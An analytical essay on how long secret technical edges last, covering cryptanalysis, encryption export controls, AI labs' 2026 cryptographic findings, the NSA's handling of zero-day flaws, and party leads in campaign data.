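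IBM and the NSA's edge in differential cryptanalysis lasted about fourteen years. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their own work on the method. Sean Murphy published it in 1990 in another attack on FEAL, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon after. The NSA's edge may have lasted longer, since the agency could have known the method before IBM did. In that case IBM was the first independent discoverer, and the NSA kept its edge because IBM agreed to stay silent.

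One likely reason this secret lasted more than twice as long as that of public-key cryptography is that IBM had hardened the most obvious target. Academics who wanted to break a cipher would naturally start with DES, the best-known civilian one, but comparing pairs of messages hardly helps an attacker against it. FEAL was much weaker against this method, presumably because its designers had never heard of it. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, credit FEAL with motivating the first version of their attack. A weak target like FEAL would also explain why several people found the method within about two years of each other, after more than a decade in which nobody had.

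Demand probably mattered too. Businesses had an obvious use for a way to share keys without couriers, while a new way of attacking ciphers interested far fewer people. But with so few cases, it's hard to tell how much each reason contributed. The cases also leave out any secret discovery that nobody has repeated. Agencies have kept some code-breaking operations secret for decades, as Britain did with its wartime Ultra programme.

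### Export limits on strong encryption

By the 1990s, good encryption methods were in textbooks, and the US government was trying to preserve an edge in finished products instead. A simple way to attack a cipher is to try every key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, the government controlled exports of products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions until 1996. It then let companies export products with keys of up to 56 bits, the length of a DES key, if they submitted plans to develop products with "recovery features", which would let someone other than the user recover the key.

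Limits like these keep strong encryption from foreigners only if they can't make their own or buy it elsewhere. In a 1996 study, the Commerce Department and the NSA acknowledged that foreign companies sold products labelled as DES or stronger. But they suggested that some were less secure than labelled, and found that American software still dominated world markets. Their view was closer to a belief that rivals would not soon match American products than to a belief that they could not. In the same year, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government, concluded that widespread use of cryptography at home and abroad was "inevitable in the long run".

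In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products and 29 countries eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average. One German company, Brokat, started by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could obtain in American browsers, and within about four years it had won half of the European market for Internet banking software.

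The total of 805 overstates how much strong encryption was available, since most of those products did not use the stronger ciphers. The researchers found most of the new products through web searches, and Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded their work. But a foreign bank needed only one good product, and it had 167 to choose from. At least 123 of the 167 used Triple DES, which applies DES three times. The US government had published DES in the Federal Register. Foreign companies didn't need to discover anything to match the American products, because the export rules restricted finished software while the designs were already public.

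The 56-bit limit also gave foreign customers good reason to buy from somebody else, because the government was limiting them to encryption that a charity could break. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights charity, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine could have tried every possible 56-bit key in about nine days and, at the same speed, every 40-bit key in about twelve seconds.

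On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department published much looser rules, which its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes. Companies still had to submit products for review before selling them and report exports afterwards, and the government could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armies. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* credits the 1999 survey with "arguably leading to changes". The university hosted the survey, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the timing is consistent with that claim, since Hoffman's findings went to Congress in June 1999 and the administration announced the new policy in September.

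The limits may well have let American intelligence easily read foreign traffic for some extra years, because many foreign users took the weak version that came with their browser. No public evidence shows how much this was worth. The harm lasted longer than the policy. Many web servers went on supporting the old "export" ciphers for compatibility, and in 2015, fifteen years after the government relaxed the limits, researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that exploited these ciphers. An attacker who controlled the connection between a browser and a server could trick the two into using a 512-bit export key, which by then was short enough to break. For FREAK, breaking the key took about $100 of rented computing time. Americans were as exposed as the foreigners for whom the government had required weak encryption.

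### Two AI labs find weaknesses separately

On 2 December 2026 the NSA advised the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems chosen to resist future quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the advisory as saying that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Eight technology companies backed the NSA's call that day. The NSA and two other government offices also announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how these mixed messages confused even security experts.

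Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The labs had restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The weaknesses are unrelated to the papers Anthropic had published that week on post-quantum ciphers.

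Nobody has publicly named the affected ciphers. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders also don't know whether the discoveries break those ciphers or only weaken the assumptions behind them. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government had been discussing this with the labs since the summer and had asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the labs did.

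Unlike most officials who made forecasts about the atomic bomb, the labs are acting as if their edge will be short. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs". Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that mathematical discoveries will stay within a few labs or one country. The labs and Goldwasser are also arguing against limits on research. The labs want to continue that research, and Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But the labs' early migration is stronger evidence than their words, because it takes money and effort.

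British officials sound less hurried. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Whitehouse expected it to remain "the domain of national security" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This predicts an edge shared by a few governments, with no end date. The centre has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important British systems, more than three years after the labs expect to finish. That may be fine, since about 70% of British Internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, but the remaining systems depend on the prediction holding for several years.

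### What are a third party's chances?

Two labs made separate finds, so it is very unlikely that either was a fluke. Both finds came "in recent months", so the second followed within months of the first, whereas GCHQ was alone with its discoveries for years. A third lab with an equally good model would probably find something too if it looked.

It's much less clear whether a weaker lab, or a government without such a model, would succeed. Neither lab copied the other, but their finds were not statistically independent, because the labs have similar models, can draw on the same published mathematics, and both went looking for weaknesses. Something similar happened in the late 1980s, when one weak cipher, FEAL, led several researchers to the same method. The two finds are therefore weaker evidence about everyone else than two unrelated successes would be. The public also doesn't know how many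 other groups tried and failed. VandeHei says Google made progress "to a lesser extent".

An earlier discovery suggests that access to a good model matters more than money. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a flaw in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) puts the cost at around $100,000 in computing time, which many governments and companies could afford. If the December discoveries were similarly cheap, which no outsider has been able to check, they may stay exclusive only until a rival has a good enough model.

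The joint statement also leaves open whether the labs found the same weaknesses. Biologists have a method for a similar problem, estimating the size of an animal population from how many animals turn up in two separate searches. If one lab found n₁ weaknesses, the other found n₂, and m of these were the same, then a rough estimate of how many there are to find is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two labs each found four weaknesses. If all four were the same, the estimated total is four, and a third lab of similar skill would probably find them too. If only one was the same, the estimated total is sixteen. A third lab would have only about a one in four chance of finding any particular weakness, but it would still be likely to find some. The estimate is usually too low when both searchers favour the same easy targets, as two similar AI models might. Overlap therefore matters much more for how long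 a particular weakness stays secret than for whether a rival finds any weakness at all.

The warnings may have helped rivals a little. After Hiroshima the Soviets knew that a bomb was possible, and every government now knows that an AI model can find weaknesses in ciphers in current use. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, publicly advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common type of public-key cryptography, which narrows the search. But rivals already had reasons to look, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, notes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had earlier predicted in public that some of the labs' unpublished algorithms would break ciphers in use. The government could also hardly have persuaded thousands of organisations to replace their encryption without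 giving a reason.

A rival could also benefit from breaking today's ciphers after the migration to new encryption is finished. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. If one of them finds or steals a way to do so in 2030, it will be able to read whatever it recorded before the switch.

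## Could an intelligence agency keep software flaws that nobody else could use?

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to the maker, who can fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into computers. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if attackers can use it before the maker has a fix. Keeping a zero-day secret puts the agency's own country at risk, which was much less of a problem in the Second World War. The cybersecurity scholar Buchanan points out in *Nobody But Us* that Germany and the United States used different cipher machines, so American codebreakers could attack the German one without weakening their own. Today an agency that leaves a flaw in Windows unfixed to spy on a foreign army also leaves it in its own government's computers.

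### The "nobody but us" rule

The NSA's answer to this problem was NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". For each flaw, the agency judges whether anyone else could find and use it. If so, the agency should report the flaw, but it may keep one that only the United States could find or use. Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA from 1999 to 2005, gave the example of a flaw that weakens encryption but takes four acres of supercomputers to exploit. He saw no ethical or legal duty to get such a flaw fixed.

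An agency that expects to be the only one able to use a flaw is predicting, with no end date, that rivals cannot match its capability. That prediction is most plausible when the edge depends on something a rival would have to build or could never have. Buchanan gives several examples, including two advantages that Russia can't copy. By a leaked NSA estimate, about 90% of the world's Internet traffic at one time crossed the United States, where the agency could tap it. American companies also hold much of the world's data and have to obey American courts.

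Hayden's supercomputers are a weaker example because several governments could afford them. Buchanan cites an estimate that a machine costing several hundred million dollars could break one widely used piece of encryption a year, and that the first success would open two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks.

Most software flaws can be exploited without a machine like that. RAND studied a collection of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and found that developers took a median of 22 days to go from finding a flaw to having a working exploit. For flaws like these, the NOBUS rule depends almost entirely on a guess that nobody else will find them.

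Since 2010, the NSA and other parts of the US government have decided together whether to keep a software flaw. Schneier describes this Vulnerabilities Equities Process in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*. Most of the details are secret, but in 2014 the White House published some of the questions that officials ask, including how much critical infrastructure uses the software, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and how likely someone else is to discover the flaw.

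Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, said the government reported 91% of the flaws it found. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* questions whether the share is that high and suggests that the agency hands over the less useful flaws. The figure also counts every flaw equally, so an agency that found 100 flaws and kept the nine most dangerous would still have reported 91%.

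After the WannaCry attack of May 2017, Hayden wrote on the website of the Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, that the NOBUS "comfort zone" had become considerably smaller because other states and powerful private companies were catching up. He also noted that far more of the flaws were now in devices that Americans used too, and said that both changes were pushing the NSA towards reporting flaws instead of keeping them. Buchanan adds that ordinary messaging apps now encrypt messages so well that tapping cables and serving legal demands on companies produce less than they used to. Agencies therefore have more reason to break into people's devices, which makes them more dependent on software flaws, and rivals can match those much more easily than advantages in geography or law.

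### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows and let a hacker who had broken into one computer quickly take over others on the same network. One NSA employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Former employees told the Washington Post, as quoted by Techdirt, that some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw because it was so dangerous, but others thought this would be "disarmament". The NSA used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

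In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which some analysts think is Russian, began to publish stolen NSA documents and tools. Someone, probably the NSA, then warned Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, which Microsoft fixed on 14 March 2017. A month later the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited the flaw. On 12 May other hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. SC Magazine reported more than 300,000 infected computers, and Fortune (2017) reported infections in at least 150 countries. WannaCry forced parts of Britain's National Health Service to shut down. In June a more destructive attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue. Buchanan (2019), in *Why Are the U.S.'s Cyber Secrets Getting Stolen?*, puts the damage from attacks that the leaks helped to enable at more than $10 billion.

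Microsoft released a fix two months before WannaCry, but it did not protect people who hadn't installed it or who used old versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, far fewer computers would probably have been vulnerable by 2017.

The NSA may have lost its exclusive edge even before the leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec revealed that a Chinese group known as APT3 had used related American hacking tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Buchanan thinks the group most likely saw the NSA's hackers at work and copied their tools. He does not think the NSA necessarily made a major mistake, because any agency that hacks foreign computers risks discovery, and the NSA copies foreign hackers in the same way. Such copying is relatively rare, but it means an agency risks losing its edge each time it uses its tools. It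 also makes it hard to measure how long an edge lasts, since the public learned about APT3's tools only years later.

### The back door in Juniper's equipment

Sometimes the NSA created flaws itself. Encryption needs random numbers, and Dual_EC_DRBG was a US government-approved standard for generating them. The NSA was the standard's only editor and, according to Buchanan, used this position to insert a back door. Anyone who knew a secret about certain numbers in the method could decrypt messages that relied on the method. The NSA also reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use it in some products. The back door seemed to be an ideal NOBUS ("nobody but us") capability because it was useless without the secret.

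In 2008 somebody changed the software of Juniper, a network equipment maker, in a way that made it vulnerable to this back door. Buchanan thinks the NSA was probably responsible, although there is no proof, and Juniper denies acting at the agency's direction. Juniper's customers included NATO and the US government as well as many foreign organisations that the NSA would have liked to spy on.

In 2012 someone else, quite likely a foreign intelligence service, replaced the secret numbers in Juniper's software with their own. This let them decrypt the traffic, and whoever had installed the back door probably no longer could. Less than two years later, the same intruder or another one added a password that gave them complete control of the equipment.

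If the NSA did install the back door, it may well have been right that nobody could work out the secret needed to use it. But the new intruder only had to notice the back door and alter it to work with a different secret, so the prediction of an exclusive edge failed even though the mathematics held.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The NOBUS rule is mainly about the risk that someone else will independently find the same flaw, but none of these edges is known to have ended that way. Two research groups published measurements of this risk in 2017, and their headline figures differed widely.

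In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group they code-named BUSBY. They believed the exploits were fairly similar to what a sophisticated state might have. For each one, they looked for evidence that someone else had made the flaw public. If an agency checked its stock once a year and threw out any flaws that had become public, it would throw out about 5.7% of them in the median year.

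Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records instead. They measured how often at least two parties had separately reported the same serious flaw in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system or the encryption library OpenSSL. Their first version, in July, gave a rate of 15 to 20% a year. But Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged that many of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's own automatic testing, or from one person reporting the same flaw several times. The corrected rate was 12.7% overall (340 of 2,679 flaws), ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android.

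Herr and colleagues also withdrew their July suggestion that other people finding the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They had no good way to estimate this, because nobody outside the government knows what kinds of flaws the NSA keeps.

The two studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. BUSBY's customers wanted exploits for secret use, while the flaws in the software makers' records were reported by people who wanted them fixed. Many of those people use automatic testing tools, and two people running similar tools on the same browser are fairly likely to find the same flaw. The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw only if somebody made it public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted any second report to the maker, including one from its own staff.

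Another difference probably makes the second study's figure too low. Herr and colleagues could only count second reports that arrived before the maker released a fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. Their count also depended on good records. A Google researcher and a Finnish company found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014. It is the best-known duplicate discovery, but the count omits it because OpenSSL's records credit only one of the finders.

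The studies' findings differ less than their headline figures do, because Ablon and Bogart's report also contains much higher rates. They followed 127 of the exploits over time and estimated that 21% became public within a year and 50% within five years. They put the average life of an exploit at 6.9 years, which means about 13.5% became public each year, close to the 12.7% in the other study. If only 5.7% became public each year, the average life would be about 17 years.

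The 5.7% is so low partly because it describes the median year, and some years were much worse. The stock also included flaws whose status was unknown and flaws in abandoned software, which nobody was likely to fix. The analysis of 127 exploits left these out, so it probably overstates the losses. The rate for BUSBY's whole collection is therefore probably between 5.7% and the rate from that analysis.

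Some people in the business expect exploits to have much shorter lives. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, as saying that the average life is closer to one year. His average may include exploits that stopped working because the software's maker happened to rewrite the code. Developers told Ablon and Bogart in interviews that such rewrites were the most common way to lose an exploit.

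Neither study could measure how many of an agency's secret flaws a rival agency also holds, which is what the agency most needs to know. Ablon and Bogart thought this overlap might be higher than in their data, because rival agencies look for similar flaws with similar methods, or lower, because agencies tend to keep only a few flaws for each target. According to Schneier, people inside the NSA dismiss both studies and say the agency uses whole classes of flaws that outside researchers don't know about. Schneier replies that the flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak were not consistently different from the ones outsiders find. Someone else had already found one of the five most serious flaws in that leak, but nobody knows how typical those five were of the NSA's stock.

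### The chance of staying exclusive

If someone else has a chance r of finding a flaw each year, then the chance that it stays exclusive for t years is

(1 − r)^t

The same formula, with t as the number of flaws, gives the chance that an agency keeps all of them exclusive for one year.

| Chance of rediscovery per year | One flaw stays exclusive for five years | All of ten flaws stay exclusive for one year |
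|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's headline figure) | 75% | 56% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, corrected) | 51% | 26% |
| 15% (low end of their first estimate) | 44% | 20% |
| 20% (high end of their first estimate) | 33% | 11% |

Even at the lowest rate, an agency that keeps ten flaws has a 44% chance of losing at least one within a year, although it can be 94% confident of keeping each one. The agency may not mind much, since it still has the other nine, but a single flaw can badly harm the public if it's as powerful as the one behind EternalBlue.

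The formula's assumptions that the risk is the same every year and that flaws become public independently of each other are not quite true. RAND's exploits became public faster in their first year than in the next four, when the yearly loss was about 8 to 14%. This may be because other people find the easy flaws first, although with so few exploits it could also be chance. Flaws also tend to become public in groups, because finding one leads other researchers to rush to search the same part of the code.

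Theft is a further risk, and neither study's figures include it. If an agency also has a 5% chance each year of losing its tools to a thief, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance that a flaw stays exclusive for five years falls from 75% with the 5.7% rate alone to 58%. A thief may also take the whole stock at once, so having many flaws in reserve is no protection. In March 2017, seven months after the Shadow Brokers first appeared, WikiLeaks published details of the CIA's hacking tools.

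Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leaks to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. If anything, the comparison is too mild, because leaked tools, unlike missiles, can be copied and given to everyone in the world. Hayden, who had defended the NSA's right to keep some flaws, said of the agency, "If they cannot protect the tools, I just can't mount the argument".

The data in both studies end by 2017, before AI models were much use for finding flaws, so the rates may well be higher now. Herr and colleagues noted that when a testing tool is widely available, different people are more likely to find the same flaws with it. AI models could have the same effect if an agency and its rivals use similar ones. Efforts such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws so that their makers can fix them, should also shorten the time an agency's secret flaws stay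 usable. But an agency with a much better model than anyone else might find flaws that others can't, at least until its rivals have a model as good.

### The case for keeping some flaws

After WannaCry, unnamed NSA officials defended their use of EternalBlue as necessary for foreign intelligence. Most hacking relies on flaws that already have a fix, but those flaws are no use against a target that installs every fix promptly. Against such a target, an agency may need zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. Buchanan counts at least five in Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme.

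*Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) uses RAND's figures to argue that reporting flaws quickly may not protect people very much. If a rival is unlikely to find a particular flaw, fixing it rarely stops an attack, and the agency loses a way to spy on a legitimate target. Clary concludes that a government process could be working properly even if it led to very few reports. The argument about rediscovery is reasonable, but it relies on the 5.7% figure, and Clary acknowledges that the threat of theft makes keeping flaws riskier.

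Another argument for keeping flaws is that software has so many of them. If an attacker can easily find another way in, fixing one hole achieves little. Schneier agrees that flaws are plentiful but concludes that an agency can give each one up because it can find more. He proposes that agencies report every flaw after six months, with the option to appeal for another six in exceptional cases.

At a rediscovery rate of 12.7% a year, the risk that someone else finds a flaw is about 7% over six months, compared with 49% over five years. A six-month limit on keeping flaws would still leave the agency about five months to use a typical exploit after building it. Some evidence suggests buyers can manage with short-lived exploits. One development team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if an exploit lasted at least a year. It also said it preferred its exploits to stop working after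 18 months so that it could sell new ones.

EternalBlue was unusually powerful, and the NSA might not have found another exploit like it, though an average one may be easy to replace. Buchanan concedes it's hard to judge the agency's decision without knowing what it learned in those five years. Even with the extension, Schneier's limit would have allowed Microsoft to fix the flaw about four years before WannaCry.

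## How long did one party's lead in campaign data last?

American political parties use data on individual voters to decide whom to contact and what to tell them. The Republicans were ahead at this in 2004, and the Democrats were ahead in 2008 and 2012. The Republicans said they had caught up by 2016. In 2004 some Democrats feared that the Republican lead would become permanent, and a decade later a leading scholar of campaign technology expected the Democratic lead to last for years.

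### Voter files, scores and tests

Campaigns' basic tool is the voter file, a list of everyone registered to vote. In *Hacking the Electorate*, the political scientist Eitan Hersh explains that campaigns build it mainly from public records. These records include voters' names and whether they voted in past elections, but not whom they voted for. Nearly every state's records also include age, and some include party or race. Campaigns add consumer data they buy and what volunteers learn by talking to voters at their doors.

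Analysts then survey a sample of voters, look for patterns in the answers, and use them to score everyone else in the file. This is called microtargeting. One score estimates how likely a person is to vote, and another how likely they are to support the candidate. The public broadcaster GBH compared the turnout score to a credit score.

Support scores matter because a reminder to vote also works on the other side's supporters. Suppose reminders raise turnout by two percentage points among 1,000 people, which brings out 20 more voters. If 60% of them support the candidate, the candidate gains 12 votes and the opponent 8, for a net gain of 4. If 90% support the candidate, the net gain is 16. In symbols, if n is the number of people contacted, d the rise in turnout and s the share who support the candidate, then

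net votes gained = n × d × (2s − 1)

Better scores can therefore make the same work worth four times as many votes, even if nobody changes their mind.

Campaigns also test emails and advertisements by sending different versions to randomly chosen groups, then sending the most successful version to everyone else.

### What Obama's campaign built in 2012

After the Democrats beat his party, Karl Rove, the strategist behind George W. Bush's campaigns, compared the two sides' methods in *Closing the GOP's Election Data Deficit* (Rove, 2013). He wrote that Republicans scored voters once, in late spring or early summer, and hoped the scores would still be right in November, while Obama's team ran frequent surveys and kept updating its scores. Obama's team also linked its volunteers and donors to the voter file so that volunteers could contact people they knew. One application told Facebook users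 which of their friends the campaign wanted to reach. The campaign reportedly ran 66,000 computer simulations of the election every day to decide where to spend time and money.

An outside firm did Obama's microtargeting in 2008, but his campaign did it in-house in 2012. The Obama organisation did not always share its tools, even with other Democrats. OR/MS Today's *Analytics* (2013) notes that the Democratic candidate for governor of Virginia in 2009 had no such help and lost badly.

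The campaign was much more open after it won. Its engineers were soon describing their work to packed technology conferences, including one in the month of the election, according to Fortune's *Democrats retain digital talent advantage* (2015). They had used ordinary commercial services such as Amazon's cloud computing. Much of the underlying research was also public, and the political scientist Philip Klinkner pointed out that "Republicans can read journal articles".

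Alex Lundry, who worked on data for Mitt Romney's campaign, said the Republicans had 90 to 95% of the data and tools but had not connected their sources to each other. He also said they had six months to do what Obama's team did in two years, because Romney first had to win the nomination. Lundry's firm sold microtargeting to Republicans, so he had some reason to play down the gap in tools. But his account fits the Republicans' best-known failure, a program called Orca for directing volunteers on election day. It crashed that day, and they had apparently never tested it at full scale.

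### From Bush to Obama to Trump

The Republicans modelled their 2002 field programme on Democrat Al Gore's impressive organisation in 2000, according to Axios' *How competitive politics sharpened data tools and tactics*. In 2004 they added TargetPoint, one of the first microtargeting firms, and people in both parties thought Bush had much better voter data than John Kerry.

Republicans then lost interest. One Republican told the columnist Thomas Edsall (2013), in *The G.O.P.'s Digital Makeover*, that after 2004 Bush could not run again and "Karl [Rove] just stopped caring". A small group of Democratic activists feared a permanent Republican advantage and set out to prevent one. Harold Ickes, a former White House official, used $10 million from George Soros to create the database company that became Catalist. The Democratic Party built its own shared voter database, VoteBuilder. Obama's 2008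 campaign used that database and added millions of records of its own contacts with voters.

Republican operatives founded a private company, Data Trust, in 2011 to manage the party's voter data, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2020). This was too late to help Romney's 2012 campaign much. After he lost, the Republican National Committee's *Growth & Opportunity Project* (2013) recommended better data and a new institute for analysing it. The report surveyed 227 Republican campaign professionals, who rated the Democrats ahead on 23 of 24 measures. By July 2014 the committee had a new scoring system and a voter file with 18 years of contact history, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Election Tech Tuesday* (2014).

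In 2016 the Republican National Committee openly copied Obama's methods, including small neighbourhood teams that each covered 8,000 to 10,000 target voters. GBH's *Here's Why the Republican National Committee Says It Won Tuesday* (2016) reports the committee's count of 24 million door knocks, up from 11.4 million in 2012. The committee also said it spent $200,000 to $300,000 a day on Facebook for 150 days, or $30–45 million. Donald Trump's advertising director, Gary Coby, said the campaign tested 40,000 to 50,000 combinations of advertisements on Facebook each day, according to Axios' *How Trump's data operation helped him win*. All these figures come from the winners, who wanted credit for the victory.

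### Would the Democrats stay ahead?

People disagreed from the start about how long the Democrats' lead would last. In November 2012 the journalist Sasha Issenberg wrote that the gap might be too large for enthusiasm to close "anytime soon". Cyrus Krohn, who had run online campaigning for the Republican committee, expected his party to catch up without much difficulty if it made systematic changes. Rove thought that campaign technology had "the shelf life of a banana". Larry Grisolano, who had directed Obama's paid media, warned Democrats in April 2013 that Republican clumsiness would not last and that the best tools of 2016 did not exist yet.

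In Good Authority's *The Democratic advantage in digital, data, and analytics isn't going away easily* (2015), the communication scholar Daniel Kreiss argued that the Republicans "may not be able to catch up quickly", even with a lot of money, because the Democrats had many more experienced people and many more firms to employ them between elections. He and his colleagues had traced the careers of people who worked on technology and data for presidential campaigns between 2004 and 2012. Democratic campaigns had hired 503 such staff and Republican campaigns 123. Former Democratic staff had founded 75 firms, and former Republican staff 19.

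In 2016, Kreiss wrote in Good Authority that the Democratic edge in campaign data should continue "for years to come, even under a President Trump". Trump was then about to become the Republican nominee and had called data "overrated".

Several people in the business agreed. The head of NGP VAN, which runs the Democrats' shared platform, spoke of a "sustained advantage" in AdExchanger's *Democrats Have High Expectations For 2016 As Their Tech And Data Advantage Widens*, though he was also describing his own product. Data specialists working with Republicans told the Associated Press that Trump was behind by "months, even years". In its article *Donald Trump Trails Hillary Clinton When It Comes to Use of Voter Data* (2016), Andy Barkett, the Republican committee's former chief technology officer, said Trump's campaign would need six months to build and connect the necessary systems, but the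 election was five months away.

### What the staff counts got right

Kreiss was right that the Democrats would still have more people in 2016. Hillary Clinton built a large in-house digital team, while Coby described his own side as "just a few guys and a big Twitter account". Barkett may well have been right about the six months too. But Trump didn't need to build a system from scratch, because he could use the one the Republican Party had been building since 2011.

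It's harder to say whether the prediction of a lasting edge failed. Kreiss gave no date, and nobody seems to have compared the two parties' data in 2016 well enough to settle it. The election result doesn't settle it either, because a party can win with worse data. Accounts that Axios collected from more than two dozen campaign staff and advertising experts suggest that the Democrats' edge had at least become much less useful. Kreiss had expected new firms to preserve the Obama campaign's knowledge, and they probably did, but after 2012 the campaign's data was split among several organisations, including Catalist, the party and Civis Analytics, a company founded by Obama's chief analyst. Clinton's campaign had to work with the party to put a usable collection together.

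The number of staff was also a poor measure of who was ahead. Kreiss (2016), in *Prototype Politics*, gives slightly revised totals of 507 Democratic and 123 Republican staff, with these numbers for the general-election campaigns:

| Election | Democratic staff | Republican staff | Ratio | Party thought to be ahead in data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 34 | 6 | 5.7 | Republican |
| 2008 | 131 | 15 | 8.7 | Democratic |
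| 2012 | 342 | 87 | 3.9 | Democratic |

In 2004 Kerry had almost six times as many of these staff as Bush, yet both parties thought Bush was ahead in campaign data. Part of the reason may be that the count leaves out people at outside firms like TargetPoint. Between 2008 and 2012 the Democrats' lead grew from 116 staff to 255, but the ratio of Democratic to Republican staff fell by more than half. Someone looking at the ratio in 2012 could have concluded that the Republicans were already catching up.

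In the revised figures, 65 of the 507 Democrats (13%) and 14 of the 123 Republicans (11%) founded firms. Democrats founded more firms mainly because there were more Democrats, so the count of new firms adds little to the argument. Few people on either side worked on data for more than one presidential campaign. Only 72 of Obama's 342 staff in 2012 had worked on an earlier campaign, compared with 22 of Romney's 87. The Democrats therefore had more experienced staff than the Republicans, but fewer than the totals suggest.

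### How the Republicans caught up

*Prototype Politics* gives a good reason to expect a reversal. Kreiss finds that parties change their methods after losing an election they think they should have won. They look for a reason, study the winner, and give money and jobs to people who promise to fix the problem. The Democrats did this after Kerry lost in 2004, and the Republicans did it after Romney lost in 2012. John McCain's defeat in 2008 had much less effect, because many Republicans thought no campaign could have won in that economy. Winners have less reason to change, as was the case for the Republicans after 2004. If this is right, Romney's loss both revealed the Democrats' lead and started the Republican effort that ended it.

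Commercial suppliers made catching up easier. Around 2010, companies were developing automated advertising and tools that match a campaign's email list to people online, and they sold these to businesses as well as campaigns. In early 2013 the Republican committee was looking for a company to help build a more open database, according to ProPublica (2013). Specialist political firms spread methods less widely, since most work for only one party. Civis hired more than a third of Obama's 54 analysts and took on mostly Democrats as political clients, which helped other Democrats, including candidates for lower offices, but not Republicans. Political loyalties could also keep tools from a party's own candidate, as when i360, a data company allied with the conservative Koch brothers, refused to work with Trump.

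Facebook, Google and Twitter sold to both parties. From 2012 Facebook also offered presidential campaigns dedicated staff, who advised on overall strategy as well as advertisements, according to Campaign for Accountability's *Partisan Programming* (2018). In 2016 Coby insisted that technology companies send people to the Trump campaign's office in Texas if they wanted its business. Kreiss and Shannon McGregor interviewed him and dozens of others. They concluded in BuzzFeed News' *Forget Russian Trolls. Facebook's Own Staff Helped Win The Election* that Trump probably gained more from this help than Clinton because he had so few staff of his own. Vice News' *Trump campaign had help from 8 Silicon Valley staffers* reports that the companies offered Clinton similar support, but her campaign preferred to use its own people.

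Kreiss had assumed in his forecast that a campaign needed its own experts, but by 2016 it could borrow them from the companies that sold the advertising. The Democrats' larger team was still an advantage, though a much smaller one once Republicans could get expert help in a few months.

### Was the edge ever large?

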